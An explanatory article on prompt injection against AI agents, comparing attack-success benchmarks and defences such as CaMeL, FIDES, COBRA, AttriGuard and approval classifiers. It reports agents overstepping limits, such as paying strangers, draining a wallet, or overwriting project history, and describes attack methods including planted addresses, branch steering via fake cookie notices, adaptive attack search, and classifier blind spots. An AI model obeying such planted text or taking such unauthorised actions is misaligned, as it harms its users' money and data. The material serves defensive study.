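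In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor put Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and both Gemini 4 models through the same test, which allows a comparison that the developers' own reports don't. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on methods its researchers had found in real products. It gives the results at k = 5, with a 95% margin of error.

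| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

The margins of error for Astra and the two Claude models overlap so much that their order could easily be due to chance. Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and the Claude models don't overlap, so Carbon's lead on this test is probably real. Opus 5 beat every other company's model in Anthropic's report but did no better than Astra here. Sets of attacks differ in their strengths, so a claim that a model is "the most robust" holds only for the attacks used to test it.

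PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises its benchmark as having the highest attack success rates against leading models from every provider, so it had reasons to build a test that models fail. The absolute rates are therefore a poor estimate of ordinary risk. But these incentives give PromptArmor no obvious reason to favour one model maker over another, so the differences among all the models tested are more useful. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models, and in 91.4% for Grok 4.5. Many agents run on models well below the top of the table, often because those models are cheaper.

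Earlier system cards made even this limited comparison difficult. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without showing how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. A reported halving of the success rate could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 80% to 40%.

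### Why fixed tests mislead

A fixed test uses the same attack texts on every model. It is cheap to run and lets a company compare this year's model with last year's. It becomes less informative over time, because developers train on similar attacks and attackers move on to others. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark on which its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. An attack success rate near zero on such a test could mean that the model resists attacks in general, or only that the test's attacks are out of date.

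*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes new attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. As the title suggests, attackers can study how a defence works once it has been published or sold. Tests that leave out such tailored attacks only measure how well a defence resists attackers who don't know about it.

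An *adaptive* test lets the attacker learn from failed attempts. SecurityWeek describes one such method used by Google DeepMind, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. The software writes several attack texts, tries them on the model, discards those that fail, and develops the promising ones until one succeeds. The method works without information about the model's internals. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, both of which are now old models.

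Google tests this way because it considers weak attacks a poor measure of how easily a system can be fooled. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* adds a restriction that the Gray Swan competition lacked. Google's attacker does not know the conversation in advance, so it has to find a text that works across many conversations. This is closer to the position of someone who sends an invitation to a stranger. It would underestimate the risk from a colleague who knows what Ruth asks her assistant every morning.

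In the same report that gives Opus 5's 2.0%, Anthropic warns that fixed tests can provide "a false sense of security". The warning applies to the 2.0% too, because the IPI benchmark is a fixed collection of 1,130 texts that people wrote to beat other models. Nobody revised them after they failed against Opus 5, so "within 15 attempts" means 15 tries from an existing list, and a person who learned from each failure might need fewer. Shade's coding attacks are closer to an adaptive test, and they succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each.

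Anthropic replies that these tests are designed to favour the attacker. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. This is a good argument about attacks on a company's private setup, but it is weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because attackers can practise on their own copy without alerting anyone. Before earlier releases, Anthropic had also paid members of the public to attack its newest model directly. In July 2026 it was still setting up that programme for Opus 5, so the card contains no results from people paid to attack the model itself.

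Tests built around injected instructions can also miss attacks that contain none, such as the false account number on Ruth's invoice.

### Attempts outside tests

A success rate is the share of attacks that work once they have reached an agent. The number of people harmed also depends on how often attacks reach agents, which is much harder to measure.

One way to measure attempts is to search public web pages for planted instructions, as Google has done with a crawl. An agent may never visit a given page, or its model may ignore the text. One person can also copy the same text onto thousands of pages. The total depends on what the researcher counts as malicious, too, because a site's owner might address AI models as a joke, to keep them away, or to get a product recommended. A public crawl also can't reach inboxes, private calendars or company documents, which carried most of the attacks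 on assistants described earlier. A rise in the number of pages with planted instructions is good evidence that more people are attempting attacks, but it reveals little about how many agents have followed the instructions.

Security companies count the text and tool calls that their software flags on customers' systems. These counts can include attacks in private channels, but they also include false alarms, and they rise when a company signs up new customers or makes its filter more sensitive, even if attackers do nothing new. They leave out attacks that got through undetected, and if the software blocks whatever it flags, most of the attacks they include are failed ones.

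The known cases show that counts of attempts and losses can differ widely. Zscaler's payment pages and the instruction file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer count only as attempts, while the theft from Grok's wallet counts as both an attempt and a loss.

To get from attempts to successful attacks, one has to multiply:

successful attacks = items of outside text read × share that contain an attack × success rate

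Dziemian and colleagues note that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 a day, one in 10,000 contains an attack, and attacks succeed 0.2% of the time, as single attempts did against Opus 5. The agent would carry out an attacker's action on average once every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. If a million people used such an agent, about 200 attacks would succeed every day.

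The middle number, the share of items that contain an attack, is a guess, and the estimate changes in proportion to it. If only one item in a million contained an attack, there would be two successes a day among the million users. The 0.2% is also uncertain because it comes from attacks already shown to work on several models, and most criminals' first attempts would fall well short of that standard. However, a criminal who perfected one text on a private copy of the model could do far better than 0.2%. Both the number of attempts and the quality of the texts would probably rise if agents began to hold more money.

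A low number of recorded losses is weak evidence of safety. Like the low count of prompt injections in OWASP's incident data, it could also mean that few people have tried an attack or that nobody reported what happened.

### Near-solved, or still too frequent?

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security specialist Bruce Schneier as saying "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". Schneier thought most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist.

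Anthropic and OpenAI now train against these attacks and publish results, which have improved quickly. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in the coding test and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser test. With auto mode on, professional testers' attacks on Opus 5 failed every time. Someone who uses Opus 5 as a browser agent for shopping and research, and who would notice a strange purchase, has reason to consider the problem nearly solved for their purposes.

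The other half of Schneier's statement depends on what "secure" means. If a secure system is one that no attacker can make misbehave, nothing published since then contradicts him. Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest model on PromptArmor's test, failed some of the time. Opus 5 failed in a third of the coding scenarios when Shade had 200 attempts at each, and in four of the 40 when an extra safeguard was added. A product used by millions of people will face attackers willing to make 200 attempts.

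The optimistic reading also applies to fewer agents than readers of the headlines might assume, because it is based on the best models with the best safeguards, in the settings their makers chose to test. The average rate across PromptArmor's first 21 models was more than three times the rate for Opus 5. A cheap model in a home-made harness may have no safeguard beyond its own training.

The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on how much damage one success would do. An agent with $50 a month to spend on stationery could fail 2% of the time under attack and still lose its owner less money than the hours it saves are worth. Freysa, the agent in the prize game, failed at about the same rate per message as Opus 5 did per attempt on the IPI benchmark, but its one failure gave away the whole prize.

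## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Training makes successful attacks rarer, but even the strongest models still sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text. Other defences use the surrounding software to stop a model that has read untrusted text from deciding what the agent does next, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early design that splits the work between two models. One can use tools but is never given untrusted content, and the other reads that content but has no tools. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a record of where each piece of data came from and a check before each tool call.

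### An address in the meeting notes

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to email the budget to Bob, whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. Several people can edit those notes, so the assistant has to treat them as untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out how CaMeL works, and on their account it would handle Ruth's request like this:

1. The planning model receives Ruth's request and the list of tools, but not the notes. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
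2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores them without showing them to the planning model.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the second model and asks for one thing, Bob's email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer, along with a record of its sources and of who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, a looser use of Hardy's term.
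5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The plan might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("monday-notes")
address = ask_second_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

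The planning model finishes all four lines before the interpreter opens the notes. If the notes contain a planted instruction to forward Ruth's inbox, the second model may well be fooled, but it has no tools and can return only an email address. No line of the plan reads the inbox, so the interpreter never does. Every action the agent takes belongs to a plan made from the user's request alone, a guarantee researchers call *control-flow integrity*.

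CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools themselves can be trusted, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. CaMeL therefore does not protect against a malicious connector that hides instructions in its tool description, because the planning model reads those descriptions.

### How the wrong address gets through

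The plan fixes what the assistant does but not the address it uses. Willison uses a similar request to explain why two separated models aren't enough. Text in the notes could persuade the second model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. An attacker who can edit the notes could also replace the address itself, and the second model would then return the wrong address even if it worked correctly. Both addresses have a valid format, so every line of the plan would run as written and the budget would go to the attacker.

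Only the policy can stop this, and the result depends on which policy someone has written.

| Policy for sending the file | Attacker's address | Bob's real address |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sent | Sent |
| The address must come from a trusted source, which the notes are not | Refused | Refused |
| The recipient must already have access to the file | Refused | Sent only if Bob has access |

The second policy refuses Bob's real address because the interpreter's record shows where an address came from, not whether it is correct. The third works well inside a company that keeps its file permissions up to date, but it fails whenever the email is meant to give someone a file for the first time. In either case the assistant could ask Ruth to confirm the address.

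CaMeL applies its policies only when the interpreter reaches a call, so a plan can run for a long time before its last step fails. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before anything runs. Their software maps every path the plan could take and tests rules against that map. One rule requires that, on every path, neither the recipient nor the amount of a payment comes from an untrusted source. A similar rule would immediately reject the plan for Ruth's request, since the code shows that the address comes from the second model. The software then describes the failing path to the planning model, which can try to repair the plan, for example by adding an approval step. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

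### What CaMeL cost

He et al. tested CaMeL alongside their own defence, AttriGuard, on the AgentDojo benchmark. They used four standard attacks and two models from before 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. No attack on CaMeL succeeded. However, when there was no attack, Gemini completed 38.0% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 57.6% without a defence. The average run with CaMeL took 165 seconds instead of 11 and used about ten times as much input text.

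The loss looks smaller under attack. Averaged over the four attacks, the undefended agent completed 42.7% of its users' tasks and CaMeL completed 42.5%, because the undefended agent often abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. But few agents are under constant attack, so the comparison without attacks is closer to what most users would notice.

Kolluri and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, put the performance loss from CaMeL and a similar system at up to 30% on AgentDojo. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the defended agent must finish without human help, while the undefended agent gets credit for consequential actions that a careful company would have a person approve. They tested agents using OpenAI's o3-mini under that approval rule and counted only the tasks finished without needing an approval. An ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, and one that tracked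 the origin of its data completed 50.1%. This is a good argument for a business that already requires approvals, but it will not persuade someone who lets an agent run freely and has never had a problem.

### Trust labels

The record that CaMeL keeps for each value is a form of *information-flow control*, a much older technique for limiting where data can go inside a program. The software attaches a label to each piece of data, passes labels on to anything made from that data, and checks them before an action. In the simplest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the software makes a value z from x and y, its label is:

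label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means "take the less trusted of the two":

- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

A typical policy allows a payment only if the decision to pay, and the account number, are both labelled T.

This rule is very strict when applied directly to an agent. Any text in the context may have influenced a tool call, so the software has to count all of it as an input. Once Ruth's assistant has read one invitation from a stranger, the software labels every later call U and the policy blocks all payments for the rest of the session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which data collects so many labels that they no longer distinguish anything.

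*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a named variable and shows the planning model only the name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the model's context stays trusted. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the model chooses actions one at a time and may read a variable's contents if it needs to. Doing so makes the context untrusted and restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

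FIDES can also apply different rules to different parts of a call. When Ruth's assistant sends a message, the policy might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body, such as a summary of web pages. Other labels protect secrets by listing who may read each item. If Ruth and Tom may read the budget, and Ruth, Tom and Bob may read the notes, only Ruth and Tom may read a summary of both.

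In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, one standard attack had 152 genuine successes against a basic agent. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced that to 21, and adding policy checks reduced it to zero. The 21 attacks succeeded because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. Both isolation and policy checks are therefore needed, as with Bob's address.

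The secrecy guarantee in FIDES does not cover leaks through the agent's choices, a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises. If an assistant books a taxi only when Ruth's diary contains a hospital appointment, anyone who sees the booking can guess the appointment, even though the assistant copied nothing from the diary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap but accepted it because closing it would rule out most actions after an agent had read anything confidential.

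### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL was designed for tools with clear names and arguments. An agent that operates a computer with a mouse must read the screen to find where to click, and the screen may contain untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) adapts the design by having the planning model write a plan with many branches before the agent reads the screen. A separate vision model then answers questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

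The average screen plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the average AgentDojo plan. Many of the branches in the screen plans were for situations that never arose. According to the abstract, the system retains "up to 57%" of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. With the defence, the system completed 62 of them (57%) within five attempts but only 31 (28%) on the first, so a user who runs a task once should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

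Planning in advance also exposes agents to *branch steering*, in which an attacker gets the agent to take a harmful branch already in its plan, without adding any new action. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that dismisses such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Their attacks got past two defences, checking the screenshot against the page's code and using a second vision model to confirm what the first had detected.

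*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that checks the request a click sends to a website. A policy on the click itself would not help much, because the same click can close a notice or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. COBRA gives each branch of the plan its own limits, such as which sites it may contact and what values it may submit, and separate software blocks any request that exceeds the current branch's limits.

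Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for such attacks. On the 74 attack cases that all the systems could run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, 87.8% against the screen version of CaMeL, and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of that CaMeL version's performance on harmless tasks. Foerster and colleagues had deliberately left CaMeL's policies out of the screen version, so the 87.8% doesn't measure CaMeL as a whole. It does show that a fixed plan gives an agent little protection when the attacker needs only to change a value or a choice within the plan.

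COBRA's result of zero depends on correct limits and on a description of what each request to a website does. A model writes the limits from the user's request. In a check of 30 cases, it got 28 right but made one set of limits too strict and another too loose. On another benchmark, where COBRA knew only which sites were allowed, all 14 attacks that misused an allowed site succeeded. It blocked all 14 when given descriptions of the two sites involved, but many sites publish no such description. COBRA also can't enforce a price limit if a shop's checkout request contains only product codes, because the price appears only on the screen.

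### AttriGuard's second run

AttriGuard lets the agent read everything, then tests whether the user's request or the outside text caused each tool call. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities needed to calculate the control effect defined earlier, so AttriGuard estimates the effect by rerunning the agent's current step.

For the second run, another model rewrites the tool results to keep their facts but weaken their influence. It turns anything that looks like code or a tool call into ordinary sentences, and orders into descriptions, so a command to send a report becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send one. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for an action. The agent's earlier actions stay the same, so that the rewritten text is the main difference between the two runs.

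If the agent proposes the same call again, AttriGuard allows it. If it doesn't call that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. If it calls the same tool with different arguments, a model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. The judge sees the request and the calls but not the outside text.

With AttriGuard, the four standard attacks on AgentDojo had a success rate of zero on all four models tested, and the agents generally completed about as many tasks as they did without a defence. An average run on Gemini took 32 seconds, about three times as long as with no defence but a fifth as long as with CaMeL.

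He and colleagues also tested the defences against adaptive attacks, with AttriGuard in its stricter setting. The attack software had information about how each defence worked and revised its attacks up to 200 times on each of 61 cases.

| Defence, on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 0% | 29.5% |
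| PIGuard, which detects suspicious text | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request | 0% | 82.0% |

Allowing 500 attempts raised the attack success rates for the other three defences but left AttriGuard's at 6.6%, or 4 cases out of 61. This is good evidence that the method is harder to beat than a filter, though He and colleagues designed both the defence and the test. They don't claim a guarantee like CaMeL's, and they didn't include CaMeL in the adaptive test.

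Every successful attack was designed to make the agent visit a particular website. The injected text only had to mention that more information was available there, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of its research. An attack can therefore succeed without giving a command if its goal looks like a reasonable step in the user's task.

Bob's address would probably get past AttriGuard for the same reason. Ruth told the assistant to take the address from the notes, and the rewritten notes would still contain the attacker's address as a fact. The second run would therefore propose the same email, and AttriGuard would let it through. The AttriGuard paper acknowledges that its method can't verify whether content is genuine when the user has asked the agent to rely on it. CaMeL would stop the email if it had a suitable policy.

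### Tasks that need the document to decide

The main objection to this separation is that people often want an agent to do what a document tells it to, as in the earlier to-do list example. Ruth might also ask her assistant to pay the bills in a folder according to the instructions on each one. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who concede that their designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" but consider the added security worth the loss.

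How much is lost depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contained. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by this definition and measured how many each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack.

| Kind of work | Data-dependent tasks | Basic agent, no policy checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
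|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The largest losses were in banking and messaging, where over 40% of the tasks were data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Few of the travel tasks were data-dependent, and the loss there came from GPT-4o being bad at working with hidden variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on those tasks. Better models should continue to reduce that kind of loss, but they can't help with tasks that the policy rules out.

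One approach is to extract only the answer to a narrow question from the untrusted text. If Ruth asks her assistant to schedule any meeting that her emails request, FIDES can have the second model answer only yes or no when asked whether they contain a request. The planning model sees that one word, which is too short to carry an attacker's instructions, and decides whether to create an event. This works when both answers lead to safe actions. But branch steering attacks work by changing such answers, so if a yes leads to a payment, an attacker can still cause that payment.

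The user can also vouch for the document. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with ten tasks, each of which would normally need its own approval. Their agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to endorse the email once, and the software then relabels it as trusted. Prudentia also plans around the policies from the start. In the o3-mini test, it completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. Endorsement is convenient, but it gives every line of the email the same authority as Ruth's own request. If she skims the list and misses a harmful item, the labels will no longer protect her from it.

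When a request depends on a value that only untrusted content could supply, COBRA asks the user for it before making the plan. Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with a simulated user. When the user supplied the value, the agent completed 10 of the 11 tasks and no attack succeeded. When the user told it to use the record on file instead, it completed none. With this approach, Ruth would have to find Bob's address herself, but she asked the assistant to look it up because she didn't know it.

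Software can sometimes find better evidence without asking anyone. Lim and colleagues use the fact that tools return some details in dedicated fields. An email's sender has its own field, whereas an address that an attacker writes into the text does not. Their defence, SPILLWAY, lets an agent reply to a sender without special permission. It initially refuses an address from meeting notes, just as it would refuse an injected one, but the reviewing model described earlier may then reverse the refusal. In their tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attack never redirected an action to an attacker's target. However, the reviewing model can be wrong, so the protection for Bob's address again depends partly on a model's judgement.

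Coding agents are the hardest case. When Tom asks an agent to get a stranger's project running, he wants it to follow the setup commands in the README. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that software could place more trust in documentation with a verified signature, or in changes from a known maintainer. That would help with established projects, but a signature proves only who wrote the commands, and a stranger can sign a malicious README. A planner could write a fixed plan to read the README and run its commands. Control-flow integrity would hold, but the shell would still run whatever commands the attacker had put there.

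## Approval, permission limits and sandboxes

When software can't determine whether an action is safe, it can request the user's approval. CaMeL can do this when a policy blocks a call, and many harnesses do it before they run a command, send a message or spend money. How much this protects the user depends on what clicking "approve" establishes.

### What an approval establishes

An approval authorises an action only if the user saw the action, understood its effects and could tell whether it differed from what they had asked for.

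Some products don't reliably show the action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". A draft does little harm, but anyone who chose that setting would expect to be asked. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings.

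Users may also see a request without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

An action can look right in every detail and still break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look correct because the problem lies in an earlier step.

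They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
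| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so the study is stronger evidence for giving people more information than for any particular layout. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas a real user might see hundreds of harmless ones in a row.

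A clearer display can mislead users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that few of its 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### How often people approve without looking

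Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve prompts without reading them, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which examines every request it receives, still approved 99.1% of them.

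In a controlled test, Anthropic paid for 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, the company's automated alternative, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that auto mode works, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so people at work are probably more careful than the 13.6% figure suggests. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits developers' own accounts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners on how they handled these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become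 less careful over time.

Many people skip some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell can. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

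Standing rules could reduce the number of approval prompts without removing control, but people seem reluctant to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of these seven. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed and many users would welcome. Without that call, the figure is 32%.

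Another group in the study first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. The study can't show why they were more lenient, but an "ask" rule left them with the same decisions they would have faced without setting rules.

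### Auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March that replaces most approval prompts with two automated checks. The company made it the default on its individual and team plans in August.

One check uses a probe to scan each web page, file or other tool result before it enters the model's context. The probe looks for text that seems intended to redirect the agent. If it finds any, the model still receives the text, but with a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request.

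The other check judges what goes out. A classifier, which is itself a language model, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results or the agent's own explanations, so neither a stranger's text nor the agent's reasoning can influence it directly. As Anthropic describes it, the harness handles a call in one of three ways:

- It allows tools that only read or search, along with anything the user has approved through a narrow rule.
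- It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them later.
- It sends everything else to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at more length only about calls it has flagged.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and prompts the user.

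Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test | Error measured | Quick decision alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls in which the agent overstepped | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

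The longer reasoning cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20 but lets through roughly three times as many dangerous calls. The 17% is about nine of the 52 calls, so even if those calls were a fair sample, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

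These rates are for the classifier alone. An injected instruction also has to get past the probe and the model's own training, which is why auto mode did so well in the browser tests described earlier. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The classifier now misses 7% of Apollo's artificial attacks, down from 12%.

Because the classifier's input excludes tool results, in the case of Ruth's false invoice it would include her request to pay and the payment to some account, but not the invoice that the account number came from. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't distinguish a value the agent found from one it made up, and accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injected instructions.

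OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks actions that would go outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves all but seven of the other 720. On artificial tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run code, reveal secrets or upload data. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which it approved commands it should have refused, and they don't expect such systems to offer "deterministic guarantees".

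Auto mode, an automated reviewer, is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off every check or approve requests by habit. Someone who reads each request carefully may do better without it, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Limits outside the model

A limit enforced by ordinary software works even if the model, the classifier and the user all miss the attack. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now prefers to set fixed limits on an agent's access to files, networks and programs rather than rely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

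*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) drafts permission limits from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the agent calls its first tool. At that point, no tool result has brought outside text into the conversation. The software then checks every call against the confirmed rules, which cover commands, files and network addresses, and asks the user about calls the rules don't settle. With ClawGuard, the average share of skill-file attacks that failed rose from 56.7% to 86.7% across five models. Confirming a set of rules is a better use of the user's attention than answering dozens of separate prompts, provided the user reads the rules.

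### Limits for calendars

A calendar service can issue an access token that lets an assistant read events but not create, change or delete them. In Miggo's attack, Gemini copied private meetings into a new event. A read-only token would have prevented that, though the planted text could still have affected Gemini's answer. The token would also make the assistant considerably less useful to Ruth, because it could no longer book or move meetings for her.

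In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of practitioners were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But a read-only token would have made no difference in the LayerX test, because Claude only needed to read the calendar.

A known-senders setting stops a calendar from automatically adding invitations from strangers. With this setting on, an event like the one in Zenity's attack on Comet would not have appeared on Ruth's calendar unless she responded to the email. This would have kept most strangers from reaching her assistant through the calendar, but some risk would remain because colleagues' invitations still get through and an assistant that reads email may find the same text in her inbox. Ruth would also have to check her email for genuine invitations from new suppliers.

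### Limits for wallets

A *recipient list* restricts payments to accounts that the owner has approved in advance. If the list contained the supplier's real account number, Ruth's wallet would block a payment to the false one on the invoice, however convincing the invoice was. This is the simplest protection against that fraud, but it relies on Ruth getting the right number. If the false invoice were the first she received from that supplier, she might add the attacker's account herself. She would also have to add each new supplier to the list.

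A *spending cap* applies to legitimate and fraudulent payments alike, so it limits the loss from an attack without preventing it. With a cap of $100 a day, the attacker who used Grok's posts to command Bankrbot could have taken $100 that day instead of at least $150,000. A person would need to approve larger legitimate payments. To apply the cap to a cryptocurrency such as DRB, the wallet would also need a reliable price for it.

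An *expiring permission* lets an agent make payments only during a set period. The ElizaOS agent that paid a stranger who asked on X could make transfers at any time. If its owner had allowed transfers for only an hour at a time, a request outside that hour would have failed, but a request during it could still have succeeded. Expiring permissions suit an agent that pays occasionally better than a trading bot, whose owner would have to keep renewing the permission.

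Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds a signed record, called a *mandate*, of what the user agreed to. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, explains that existing payment systems assume a person is present at checkout. They offer little support for delegating a purchase to software or proving later what the buyer wanted.

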